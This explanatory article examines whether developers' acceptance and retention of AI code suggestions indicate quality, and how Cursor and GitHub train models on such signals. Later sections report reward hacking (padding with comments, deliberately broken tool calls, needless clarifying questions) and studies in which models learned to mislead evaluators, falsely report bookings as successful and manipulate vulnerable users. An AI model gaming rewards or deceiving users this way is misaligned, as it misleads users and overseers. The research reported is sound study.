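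Users may also be wrong about their own preferences. Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, had 50 people make 750 choices about when they would want help with drafting. People ranked urgency as the most important factor, but it had no effect on their choices, which depended mostly on how much effort the writing would take. Predictions based on what people said were right 57.7% of the time, compared with 61.3% for predictions based on their behaviour. The gap is small, and the study concerned when to offer help, which people may judge less well than their own style. If a user's profile says "formal" and the user keeps making drafts less formal, the assistant could show the user both and ask which to follow.

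## Does keeping suggested code show that the code was good?

Programmers rarely explain what was wrong with a bad code suggestion. A coding tool shows a few suggested lines in grey after the cursor, and the programmer either presses a key to insert them or keeps typing. The tool can log both reactions without requesting feedback.

Programmers save their work in steps called commits. Teams usually group commits into a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can review before someone merges it into the shared code. A tool can log six signals during this process.

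| Signal | What the log records | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| shown | the suggestion appeared on the screen | whether the programmer read it |
| accepted | the programmer inserted it | whether they had checked it |
| edited after acceptance | how much the inserted code changed | why it changed |
| still present | the code remains after a set time | whether anyone looked at it again |
| committed | the code entered the project's history | whether it works |
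| reverted | a later commit undid the change | whether the code was faulty or the plan changed |

*Acceptance rate* is the share of shown suggestions that programmers accept. *Persistence rate* is the share of accepted suggestions that remain unchanged after a set time, or the rate of empty edits among them. *Accepted and retained characters* counts the characters that programmers accept and then keep. If someone accepts 100 characters and later deletes 40, the remaining 60 count. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that a new model for its Copilot tool raised this measure by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%.

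### Persistence and reported productivity

Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022), in *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, tested whether any of these signals matched how productive programmers felt. The researchers, who worked at GitHub, emailed a survey to 17,420 users of Copilot's free preview and matched 2,047 replies with four weeks of each person's usage logs. Respondents rated 12 statements, such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot", from 1 to 5, and the average was their productivity score.

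Copilot showed the average respondent 1,872 suggestions, of which they accepted 504 (27%). It then compared each accepted suggestion with the code in the file after 30 seconds and after 2, 5 and 10 minutes, and counted it as mostly unchanged if the edit distance was under 33%.

That rule has the same weakness as other uses of edit distance. Suppose a shop serves customers aged 18 or over, and the tool suggests `if age > 18:`, which turns away 18-year-olds. Correcting this inserts one character into a 12-character line, a change of 8%, so the faulty suggestion counts as mostly unchanged. Renaming `age` to `customer_age` instead takes nine insertions, a change of 75%, so the suggestion counts as changed even though the line behaves the same.

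The table shows the average persistence rates and how strongly each correlated with the productivity score.

| Time after acceptance | Unchanged | Mostly unchanged | Correlation, unchanged | Correlation, mostly unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 64% | 86% | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| 2 minutes | 56% | 80% | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 5 minutes | 51% | 77% | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 10 minutes | 46% | 76% | 0.00 | 0.04 |

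Acceptance rate had the highest correlation of all the measures, at 0.24. The share of *shown* suggestions that survived ten minutes unchanged had a correlation of 0.17, higher than those of the persistence rates in the table. That share is the acceptance rate multiplied by the persistence rate, so including persistence made acceptance a worse predictor.

This surprised Ziegler and colleagues, who explain it by saying that a suggestion can be useful as a template. A programmer who accepts ten lines and rewrites six may have gained more than one who keeps an obvious line and saves a few keystrokes. The researchers also expect that programmers eventually treat accepted code like any other code in the file and stop connecting changes to it with the tool.

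Persistence rate also doesn't measure how often the tool helped. Someone who accepts 2 suggestions out of 100 and keeps both has a persistence rate of 100%. Someone who accepts 40 and keeps 20 unchanged has a rate of 50%, but probably got more out of the tool.

The evidence that acceptance indicates good code is still weak. A correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6% of the variation in the productivity scores, and those scores measure how productive people felt, not how quickly they finished their work. Acceptance also depends on who is coding and when. Among users in the United States, the rate was 21.2% in working hours and 23.5% at weekends, and people accepted a smaller share of suggestions when they coded outside their usual hours. Ziegler and colleagues recommend the rate for coarse monitoring but not as the only criterion of quality. GitHub's customer documentation is more confident,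 describing the rate as a sign of relevance and trust and a key indicator of value.

### Predicting what a programmer will accept

Tools can also use acceptance to decide when to stay silent. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, start from the time a suggestion costs or saves. Showing it is worthwhile only if the probability that the programmer accepts it is above

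$$P^* = \frac{\text{time to check it} + \text{time spent waiting for it}}{\text{time to write the code after rejecting it} - \text{time to edit it after accepting it}}.$$

If checking takes 5 seconds, waiting takes 1, writing the code takes 40 and editing the suggestion takes 10, showing a suggestion saves time on average only when its chance of being accepted is above 6/30, or 20%. In practice these times are hard to measure well. The researchers' best model of checking time explained only 13% of its variation, so they predicted the probability of acceptance instead and hid the suggestions that programmers would almost certainly reject.

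Their data covered 535 programmers at Microsoft who used Copilot for Python over two weeks and saw 168,807 suggestions. The predictor used features of the code, the suggestion and the programmer's recent actions. It was right 81% of the time, but programmers rejected nearly four suggestions in five, so always predicting rejection would be right almost as often. A fairer measure is how often the predictor gave a randomly chosen accepted suggestion a higher probability of acceptance than a randomly chosen rejected one. It did so 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

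At one setting, the filter would have hidden 25.3% of the suggestions, and programmers had rejected 94.7% of those. Mozannar and colleagues report that this would raise the acceptance rate by 7.2%, which by their formula means percentage points, from 22.5% to 29.7%. The formula also seems to undercount the accepted suggestions that the filter hides. Out of 1,000 suggestions, programmers accepted 225. The filter would hide 253, including about 13 of the accepted ones, which leaves 212 accepted out of 747, or 28.3%. A stricter setting that hides 52.9% of suggestions would hide about one in five of the accepted ones.

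The rise in acceptance rate is an estimate from old logs, and no programmer in the study used the filter. The filter only hides some suggestions and leaves the code in the rest unchanged, so a higher acceptance rate after such a change doesn't mean that the model writes better code.

### Acceptance as a reward

If acceptance predicts usefulness, a tool could generate several suggestions and show the one with the highest predicted acceptance. Mozannar and colleagues suspected that this would favour short suggestions, because the first line of a solution is more likely to be right than the whole solution. If each line independently has a 90% chance of being right, a seven-line solution has a 48% chance.

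They tested this on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems. For each problem, they cut the correct solution off after every token, producing candidates from the first token alone to the complete solution, and scored them with a model trained on the Copilot logs. An ideal scorer would usually rank the complete solution highest. When the prompt already included at least one line of the solution, the top-scoring candidate ended within the first fifth of the solution in more than 60 problems, and in at least 40 problems it was just the first token. When the prompt contained only the problem description, the length of the top-scoring candidate was spread almost evenly from very short to complete.

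Some of this bias may come from the logs, because the scoring model learned only from suggestions that Copilot showed, and many of those may have been short. The experiment also ranked existing text and didn't train a code model on the reward. But the incentive matters to companies such as Cursor and GitHub, which train their own completion models and watch how users respond to them.

Ziegler and colleagues describe a way to inflate the acceptance rate. A tool could cut every suggestion in half and offer the second half only after the programmer accepts the first. Suppose programmers accept 27 of 100 suggestions. If they accept both halves of those 27 and reject the first half of the other 73, the acceptance rate rises from 27% to 43% (54 of 127) for the same code. The number of accepted and retained characters would stay the same, which is an advantage of counting characters, but that number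 goes up if the model writes the same function with more code.

### Useful rejections and regretted acceptances

The formula for P* counts a rejected suggestion as time lost. De Moor, van Deursen and Izadi (2024) point out in *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion* that a rejected suggestion can also help. A programmer who can't remember the name of a function may see it in a suggestion with the wrong arguments, reject the suggestion and type the call correctly. The log then records a failure even though the suggestion helped.

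A programmer may also reject a good suggestion because it arrived at a bad time. Mozannar and colleagues had 21 programmers review their sessions and label what they were doing when each of 1,096 suggestions appeared. A model predicted whether programmers accepted a suggestion with 61.9% accuracy without these labels and 83.6% with them. A tool's ordinary logs don't contain the labels, so the tool's developers can't tell whether a programmer rejected a suggestion because of its code or its timing.

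de Moor and colleagues partly avoid the problem by using another signal. If a programmer asks for a suggestion with a keyboard shortcut, they count the moment as a good one for a suggestion even if the programmer then rejects the result. This separates the question of when to help from the question of whether the help was good.

Acceptance can be just as misleading. People may accept a long suggestion to read it in place, then delete it. A study that de Moor and colleagues cite describes *drifting*, in which suggestions lead novices in circles as they try to fix a program. Each suggestion they accept along the way still counts in the tool's favour.

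Persistence has the same problem, as the faulty age check shows. The program works when the programmer tests it with customers aged 17 and 30, so the line passes the ten-minute check, enters the project's history and stays there until an 18-year-old complains. The programmer may also delete a correct line the same afternoon because the shop stops selling the product.

### How long agents' code lasts

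Coding agents such as Codex, Claude Code and Devin write whole changes and open pull requests themselves, so researchers can follow their code for months in public projects. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 open-source projects. The pull requests dated from before August 2025, and the researchers checked which lines had been changed or deleted by the end of that year. They separated agents that a developer supervises, mainly Copilot and Codex, from Devin, which takes on whole tasks.

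The hazard ratio in the table is the rate at which agent-written lines were changed, divided by the rate for human-written lines in the same repositories. A ratio below 1 means the agent's code lasted longer.

| Who wrote the code | Modified within 14 days | Modified by the end of 2025 | The same, counting every line equally | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| people | 9.6% | 34.5% | 30.1% | |
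| supervised agents | 8.3% | 24.1% | 23.3% | 0.76 |
| Devin | 12.0% | 38.0% | 23.6% | 0.95 |

Every pull request has the same weight except in the fourth column. Rahman and colleagues explain why with an example in which one pull request adds 10,000 lines that someone reformats a week later, and 99 others add 10 lines each that nobody touches. In that case 91% of the lines changed, but only 1% of the pull requests did. Devin's largest pull request held over 40% of Devin's lines, which is why Devin's rate falls so far in the fourth column. Devin's hazard ratio is below 1 although more of its code changed than people's, because the ratio compares code only within the same repository.

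Half of the lines that changed did so within about 40 days, so a check after ten minutes misses nearly all the changes. A check after several months catches them, but mixes corrections with new features and general tidying. Rahman and colleagues used commit messages to classify the commits that modified agent code, and only about 36% were bug fixes, against 33% for human code. They also found that a file's size and recent history were better than the code itself at predicting whether agent-written code would change (0.78 against 0.70, where guessing gives 0.5). How long code lasts therefore depends partly on how often people work on its file, whatever the code's quality.

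Other studies found conflicting results. Popescu and colleagues found that human-written lines lasted longer than those of every agent they studied. Xia and Miller found no significant difference in how long human and agent lines last, but they found more bug fixes to agent code. Kraishan found that people changed the code of some agents less often than human code.

Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, ran 88 versions of the analysis on their own data, varying choices such as how to follow a line when it moves and whether to count a renamed variable as a change. Supervised agents' code lasted longer than human code in more versions than chance would produce, and almost no version showed the opposite. When the researchers compared code across repositories and treated every line as separate evidence, Devin's code changed sooner in 15 of 22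 versions. But one commit often changes thousands of lines, and when they allowed for this, the number fell to 3, as many as with shuffled labels. When they compared code within repositories, no version showed a difference for Devin.

Rahman and colleagues also re-ran the designs of five published studies and found that a single design choice was enough to change each result. Survival is therefore a poor basis for ranking agents unless the ranking holds across several ways of measuring survival. Still, agents' merged code doesn't seem to be disappearing much faster than people's, at least for pull requests from the first seven months of 2025 in projects that accept both.

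People made most of the changes to agent-written code under every method. When an agent made a change, it was almost always the agent that had written the code. Those changes aren't human corrections, so a developer who collects edits as training data needs to know who made each one.

### Code that few people read

Keeping suggested code is evidence that the code was good only if someone would have noticed a fault, and teams expect to notice faults during review. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests with AI. The data covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90%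 of pull requests as AI-authored.

The usual signs of quality barely changed, much less than review did. Reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues call the merge rate essentially flat, although it slipped from 91% to 85%.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
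|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| a human review that includes a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| an automated review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests had tripled, while the number of reviewers had grown by only half. Reviewers kept up mostly by approving pull requests without comment, and the share approved this way stayed at about half throughout.

He and colleagues take the steady revert rate as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say it can't rule out slower damage. The merge rate is weaker evidence, since lenient reviewers merge bad code too. People revert a change only when they find a fault and decide to undo the whole change, so the revert rate misses faults that they fix in passing or never discover. A constant rate also means more faults in total when output doubles. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for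 all pull requests, but the data doesn't show whether the added fixes repaired old code or new.

When people review less code, keeping a suggestion is weaker evidence that it was good, as the earlier calculation for empty edits shows. Suppose 30% of changes contain a fault, a reviewer who writes a comment catches 80% of the faults, and all other changes go through untouched. If reviewers comment on 39% of pull requests, 23% of the untouched changes are faulty. If they comment on 21%, 26% are faulty. If nobody reviewed the code, 30% would be faulty, the same as before review, and the fact that code was left alone would carry no information about its quality. This calculation leaves out tests and automated reviewers, which also catch faults. But when an agent rewrites its code to satisfy an automated reviewer, the edit reflects that reviewer's standards, not a person's.

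The evidence from outside this company is less clear. *On Autopilot?* (2026) examined open-source pull requests that people wrote with AI and found that 79.0% of the merged ones had no review or comment from anyone but their author. Contributors with little ownership of the code got theirs approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covered 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests a quarter, reports much more review. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without traceable AI use, and the rate for those with traceable AI use was typically about 8 percentage points lower.

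That gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for it. For a group the paper calls fleet operators, the review rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, and it later fell below 30%. The two papers drew on different samples, which probably explains most of the disagreement. A persistence rate that pools a carefully reviewed project with one whose owner merges everything unread will mean little for either.

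Human comments per thousand lines also fell for every group in *Comprehension Audits*, including pull requests without AI. Even a recorded approval is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be that the person read the change. He and colleagues advise companies to monitor which code people no longer review. If a tool logged this alongside persistence, a developer could tell which code someone had read and chosen to leave alone, and use only that code as evidence of what people want.

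## What does a model learn when it is rewarded for being accepted and left unchanged?

Coding tools collect huge amounts of data on whether developers accept suggested code and leave it unchanged, and companies now train models on that data. Cursor, which makes a code editor, rewards its models directly based on how developers react. GitHub mostly uses a second language model to judge outputs, and checks its judgments against developers' reactions. Cursor and GitHub themselves reported all the performance figures for their models in this section.

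### A reward for being accepted

Cursor's completion tool, Tab, predicts a developer's next change whenever they type a character or move the cursor, and it handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) explains that a better model can't remove every unwanted suggestion, because sometimes the code doesn't show what the developer will do next. In those cases, the tool should suggest nothing.

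A separate filter can hide weak suggestions, as in the study by Mozannar and colleagues. Cursor instead trained Tab itself to hold back. In the simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and silence earns 0. If p is the chance that the developer accepts, showing the suggestion earns on average

$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1 - p) = p - 0.25.$$

If an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25 and showing nothing earns 0, the best policy is to show a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance earns 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. To set a different threshold τ, the reward can be 1 − τ for acceptance and −τ for rejection. Cursor's real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on jumps to other places in the code, but the company hasn't published the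 formula.

Chitnis, Yang and Geramifard (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making for Inline Text Autocomplete*, show how size can enter such a reward. They studied ordinary typing. A suggestion of L characters earns (1 − α)L − β if the user accepts it and −αL − β if not, where α is the cost of reading a character and β the cost of glancing at the suggestion, both relative to typing one character. The average is pL − αL − β, so showing the suggestion pays only if

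$$p > \alpha + \frac{\beta}{L}.$$

With their default values, the threshold is 19% for one character and 10% for five, because a shorter suggestion saves less typing. They then timed nine people and found that a suggestion took up about 10 milliseconds when it matched what the person meant to type and 50 when it didn't, whatever its length. By those measurements, almost any suggestion would save time. But people may still dislike frequent interruptions, and a line of code takes longer to check than a word, so Cursor's 25% threshold reflects a judgement about what developers will put up with.

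### Why the data has to be fresh

Cursor trains Tab with a policy gradient method. The model varies its behaviour, and training makes each action more or less likely in proportion to the reward that followed:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x)\, R(x, a)\big].$$

Here J is the average reward, a is the action (a suggestion or silence) in context x, and R is its reward. Suppose the model has a single adjustable number θ and shows its suggestion with probability σ(θ), currently one half. The gradient of the log-probability of showing is then 0.5. Each acceptance raises θ by 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 and each rejection lowers it by 0.125, before scaling by the learning rate. Three rejections cancel one acceptance, which gives the same 25% threshold. The model does not have to predict the acceptance rate explicitly.

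The formula averages over actions in proportion to how often the current model takes them, and an update changes those proportions. If the old model made a suggestion in 2% of cases and the new one makes it in 40%, a log of 1,000 old requests holds only about 20 reactions to it. A developer could count each of those reactions 20 times, but a few unusual users would then have a large effect on the update. Cursor therefore releases each new version to users and collects new reactions, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

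The formula also assumes that the mix of contexts doesn't depend on the model. But in an editor, each accepted suggestion becomes part of the code the model uses to predict the next one. The published reward counts only the immediate reaction, so it doesn't fall if an accepted line causes a problem an hour later.

### Fewer suggestions, about as many acceptances

Cursor reports that its new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher accept rate. If the old model showed 100 suggestions and developers accepted 25, the new one would show 79 and developers would accept 32%, or about 25. Rejections would fall from 75 to 54. So developers get about the same amount of usable code with fewer interruptions.

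GitHub's *Evolving GitHub Copilot's next edit suggestions through custom model training* (2025) describes a similar progression in 2025 for next edit suggestions, which propose changes to code near the cursor. The table compares each GitHub release with the model it replaced. The last column is the product of the other two changes, assuming that both are relative and that the acceptance rate is the share of shown suggestions that were accepted.

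| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Implied number accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab, September | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| GitHub, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| GitHub, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| GitHub, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

The April release gave developers more suggestions they wanted. Later releases mostly removed unwanted suggestions, which was the aim in May, after developers complained of getting too many. Other users asked GitHub for a more assertive tool, so no single threshold suits everyone.

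An acceptance rate can't show whether a tool is withholding the right suggestions. GitHub tests this by replaying moments when developers accepted or rejected an earlier suggestion and counting how often a new model makes no suggestion in each case. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), by Microsoft's Code AI and VS Code teams, reports that after supervised fine-tuning, the model withheld suggestions 1.59 times as often where developers had rejected one as where they had accepted one. After reinforcement learning, the ratio was 2.23.

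### GitHub's graders

*The road to better completions* describes how GitHub built its completion model in three steps. GitHub first trained a base model further on code from nearly 10 million repositories. It then fine-tuned the model to fill gaps in existing code, because chat models tend to repeat the code before the cursor or overwrite the code after it. Finally, it used reinforcement learning with rewards for quality, relevance and helpfulness. The release raised accepted and retained characters by 20%, but it also cut the delay by 35%, so some of the gain may come from speed.

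An early version of GitHub's reinforcement learning led to *reward hacking*, which means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. The model wrote longer completions with too many comments. A comment can't break a program, and developers have little reason to delete one, so counting retained characters might not expose the problem either. GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary comments.

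GitHub first trained its model for next edit suggestions on pull requests. The model tended not to edit unfinished code, and it did worse than a general model without special training. Pull requests contain the finished change but not the order of the edits or the ones the developer abandoned, and they include almost no cases where the right action was to do nothing. GitHub then recorded volunteers' editing sessions and fine-tuned the model on those. Fine-tuning uses only examples of good edits, so GitHub added reinforcement learning, in which a large reasoning model grades edits and can also mark them as bad.

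The newer unified model combines completion with nearby and distant edits. Its reward is 1 or 0. Fixed rules reject malformed edits and code that no longer compiles, and a language model judges the rest on 14 criteria. Developers' reactions affect the reward through this judge, because the team repeatedly compared the judge's verdicts with recorded acceptances and dismissals and had an agent revise its instructions. After 24 rounds, the judge wrongly rejected 8.4% fewer suggestions and wrongly approved 1.1% fewer, on the same examples that had guided the revisions. Microsoft's teams had also tried to pick training examples by fixed rules, some based on recorded outcomes, but these let in weak edits and left out useful ones.

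A judge doesn't prevent reward hacking if developers add simple bonuses to its score. The unified model can propose several edits at once, which lets the editor show the second without a delay, so the teams tested a bonus for responses with more edits. The table compares the medians of nine versions trained with the bonus and nine trained without it. A language model estimated the acceptance rates from recorded sessions.

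| | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| edits per response | 1.33 | 1.41 |
| malformed or inefficient edits | 0.56% | 0.73% |
| estimated acceptance | 34.4% | 30.7% |
| estimated rejection | 23.0% | 21.6% |

Some models had learned to add meaningless edits, such as trivial comments. The teams dropped the bonus, although the groups also differed in other ways and the teams make no statistical claims.

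Online tests also miss faults. Two versions met all the numerical criteria, including a test on real users, but employees then tried them and found too many suggestions, duplicated code and insertions in the wrong place. These measures can also improve without any change to the model. When the editor stopped repeating suggestions that users had ignored, dismissals per user fell by 22.4%. Moving to the full unified model, which came with its own changes to the editor, reduced dismissals by 10.1%, which was not significant after correction for the number of measures tested.

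### Composer and real-time reinforcement learning

Composer is Cursor's coding agent. Companies usually train such agents in simulated coding environments. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, argue that the computer is easy to simulate but the person directing the agent is not. Cursor therefore trains Composer on real sessions, in a cycle of about five hours:

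1. It collects billions of tokens from developers' sessions with the current version and turns their reactions into rewards.
2. It updates the model's parameters.
3. It runs the new version on a set of tests, including its own benchmark, to catch regressions.
4. It releases the new version to users.

The short cycle keeps the data on-policy or nearly so. In tests comparing versions on real users, edits by the improved Composer 1.5 persisted in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Latency also fell by 10.3%, which could itself have made users less impatient. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error, and don't define how long an edit has to last to count as persistent. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour, but most of the changes Rahman and colleagues tracked came days or weeks after a merge, too late for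 a cycle this short.

The first of two reward hacks that Jackson and colleagues describe involved tool calls, the commands an agent uses to read files or run programs. Cursor had discarded sessions with invalid tool calls, and Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1 and a task has a 30% chance of success. A real attempt then earns −0.4 on average. In the basic policy gradient formula, discarding an example has the same effect as giving it a reward of 0, since neither changes the model. Training could therefore make broken calls more likely without rewarding them, because it made real attempts less likely and some of the lost probability could go to broken calls. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples.

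The second hack was harder to recognise. Part of the reward came from the edits Composer made, so a reply without an edit carried no risk, and Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. A question is the right reply to an ambiguous request, but the reward didn't discourage unnecessary ones. The share of replies with edits would have kept falling steeply if Cursor hadn't noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward.

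Both hacks depend on an action that the reward doesn't penalize. Tab's reward includes such an action on purpose because users hadn't asked for a suggestion, but Composer's users had asked for the work.

Jackson and colleagues argue that hacking is harder to hide from real users than in a simulation, because people who need working code complain, and each hack then serves as a bug report. That holds only for failures that users notice, since an edit with an unnoticed fault draws no complaint and counts as persistent.

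### Four ways to lower the edit cost

Suppose an agent makes ten changes to a program, each with a 20% chance of a fault. The developer notices 80% of the faults, and fixing each one they notice takes five tokens of editing. The expected amount of editing is 10 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 5 = 8 tokens. The table shows three ways to halve it.

| | Changes made | Edit cost | Faults left in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
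| at the start | 10 | 8 | 0.4 |
| half as many faults per change | 10 | 4 | 0.2 |
| half as many changes | 5 | 4 | 0.2 |
| faults half as likely to be noticed | 10 | 4 | 1.2 |

A reward based on edit cost treats the last three rows as equally good, although the code in the last row has three times as many remaining faults as the code at the start. A fourth way to reduce edits is to change the user. Developers who get used to accepting code without reading it will notice fewer faults, which produces the same numbers as the last row. People who come to like the model's style will stop correcting it.

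Reinforcement learning can help a model write correct code. In one benchmark, GitHub's models fill gaps in Python programs and unit tests check the result. The unified model's pass rate for missing blocks of several lines rose from 53.9% after fine-tuning to 75.9% after two rounds of reinforcement learning. The gain is somewhat overstated because Microsoft's teams used this benchmark to select versions of the model. The model also learned from the judge, not directly from acceptance. Cursor's accounts of this training don't include a comparable test of correctness for Tab or Composer.

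The model learns to do less, as companies have repeatedly observed. Tab made fewer suggestions, as intended, but Composer also learned to ask questions and make broken tool calls, which nobody intended. Acceptance also favors short completions, which again rewards doing less. If the reward instead counts retained characters or the number of edits, the model learns to produce more and pads its output with comments.

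A model may learn to write output that is hard to check, though the evidence is disputed. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) rewarded a 7-billion-parameter code model for passing the two simplest tests of each problem, to imitate how people check programs. Ten students then had ten minutes to judge each program and could write their own tests. They approved the model's programs 14.3 percentage points more often after training than before, though the programs were barely more often correct. Among problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of programs the students accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The incorrect programs had become less readable, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, and more of them passed the students' tests.

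In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that the experiment had cut off about a third of the programming prompts and limited programs to 384 tokens. The model may have written dense programs just to fit that limit. A second experiment, on questions about long stories, had more serious flaws. The model usually received too little of the story to find the answer, and the reward model received none of it. When Chandna and colleagues used a newer model and gave the story to both that model and the reward model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared.

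They didn't repeat the programming experiment or the tests with people, so the programming result is in doubt but not refuted. Wen and colleagues also found that a model trained on true correctness misled people far less often, which suggests that a reward based on thorough tests is safer than one that depends on what a hurried person notices. Neither Cursor nor GitHub reports that code became harder to check, but the measures they publish wouldn't show it.

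A model rewarded for having its output accepted unchanged might also learn to influence the user. The closest experiment used ratings instead of edits. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B on approval from simulated users. In one task, users asked the model to book a trip, but the booking tool failed without the users seeing it. The users disliked hearing about errors, and the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. It also learned to talk users out of a trip, for instance by mentioning the weather in New York. Like Composer's questions, talking users out of a trip avoids a task that is likely to fail.

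In another task, the model advised simulated users about harmful choices such as trying a drug. Users who made those choices had a pleasant experience and later gave better ratings, so the model learned to leave out the drawbacks. Its messages raised the reward by changing what users did.

The simulated users were designed to be gullible. But when Williams and colleagues made only 2% of the users in a therapy task vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged harmful behaviour only with them. Tests for flattery and toxicity often didn't detect the change. Using a language model to filter out problematic conversations helped somewhat, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. A grader like GitHub's therefore reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

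No company has reported that edit-based training changed its users' habits. Tab's published reward gives the model only a weak incentive to change them, because it rewards each suggestion only for the user's immediate reaction. The risk is greater for an agent whose reward covers a whole conversation. GitHub is exploring a version of next edit suggestions that becomes more or less active depending on how each developer responds. If a developer accepts code without reading it, such a tool might suggest more code to them.

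People's checking habits can also change without any training pressure. He et al. found that reviewers at one company commented on a smaller share of pull requests as the amount of AI-written code increased. When people check less, persistence rises even if the model stays the same. A randomised comparison of two models partly corrects for this, since both groups have formed the same habits. A long upward trend in persistence, however, doesn't show that the model is improving.

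### Whose edits train the model

A company can learn only from users whose records it may use. In March 2026 GitHub announced that from 24 April it would train on data from people with Copilot's individual plans (Free, Pro and Pro+) unless they opted out. *Updates to GitHub Copilot interaction data usage policy* (2026) lists, among other data, "outputs accepted or modified by you", the code around the cursor, prompts, comments, file names and ratings, so the data covers x, y and the user's correction of y. Developers who had already refused to share data for product improvement remain opted out.

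GitHub excludes the Business and Enterprise plans and all enterprise-owned repositories from training. Heise's *Only with opt-out* (2026), a German news report, adds that students and teachers with free Pro plans are exempt. GitHub doesn't train on stored private repositories, but Copilot processes their code while a developer works on it, and snippets of that code can enter the training data. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) also allows GitHub to share the data with companies in its corporate group, such as Microsoft, but not with outside model providers. Opting out stops collection from then on, and users can ask GitHub to delete personal data.

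The resulting sample is skewed because it includes hobbyists, freelancers and other individual subscribers but not teams whose employers pay for Copilot. Some organisations also keep their code out of the individual plans. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* allows staff to use Copilot on university code only through the university's managed licences, unless they switch off training and get written approval first. The data therefore probably contains little code written to an organisation's internal standards, and few edits that make suggestions fit those standards.

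The people who opt out are probably not a random group either. Heise reports complaints that the setting applies to the whole account, not to individual repositories. A freelancer with one confidential client has to opt out for all their work, including public projects. GitHub's announcements don't give the share of users who opt out.

In many individual projects, only the author reads the code, so an untouched suggestion is weaker evidence that the code is good. Frequent users also leave more records, so a few who accept nearly everything could outweigh many careful users unless GitHub limits how much data each person contributes.

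GitHub has partly balanced this by training on the interactions of Microsoft employees. It credits this training with higher acceptance rates in several programming languages, and it plans to add its own staff's interactions. These employees are professional developers, but they come from one group of companies with its own conventions. Jackson and colleagues are exploring the opposite approach, in which Cursor would adapt Composer to particular organisations by training on their sessions. Such a model could learn a team's conventions from its edits, but it would also learn that it isn't penalised for the mistakes the team tends to miss.
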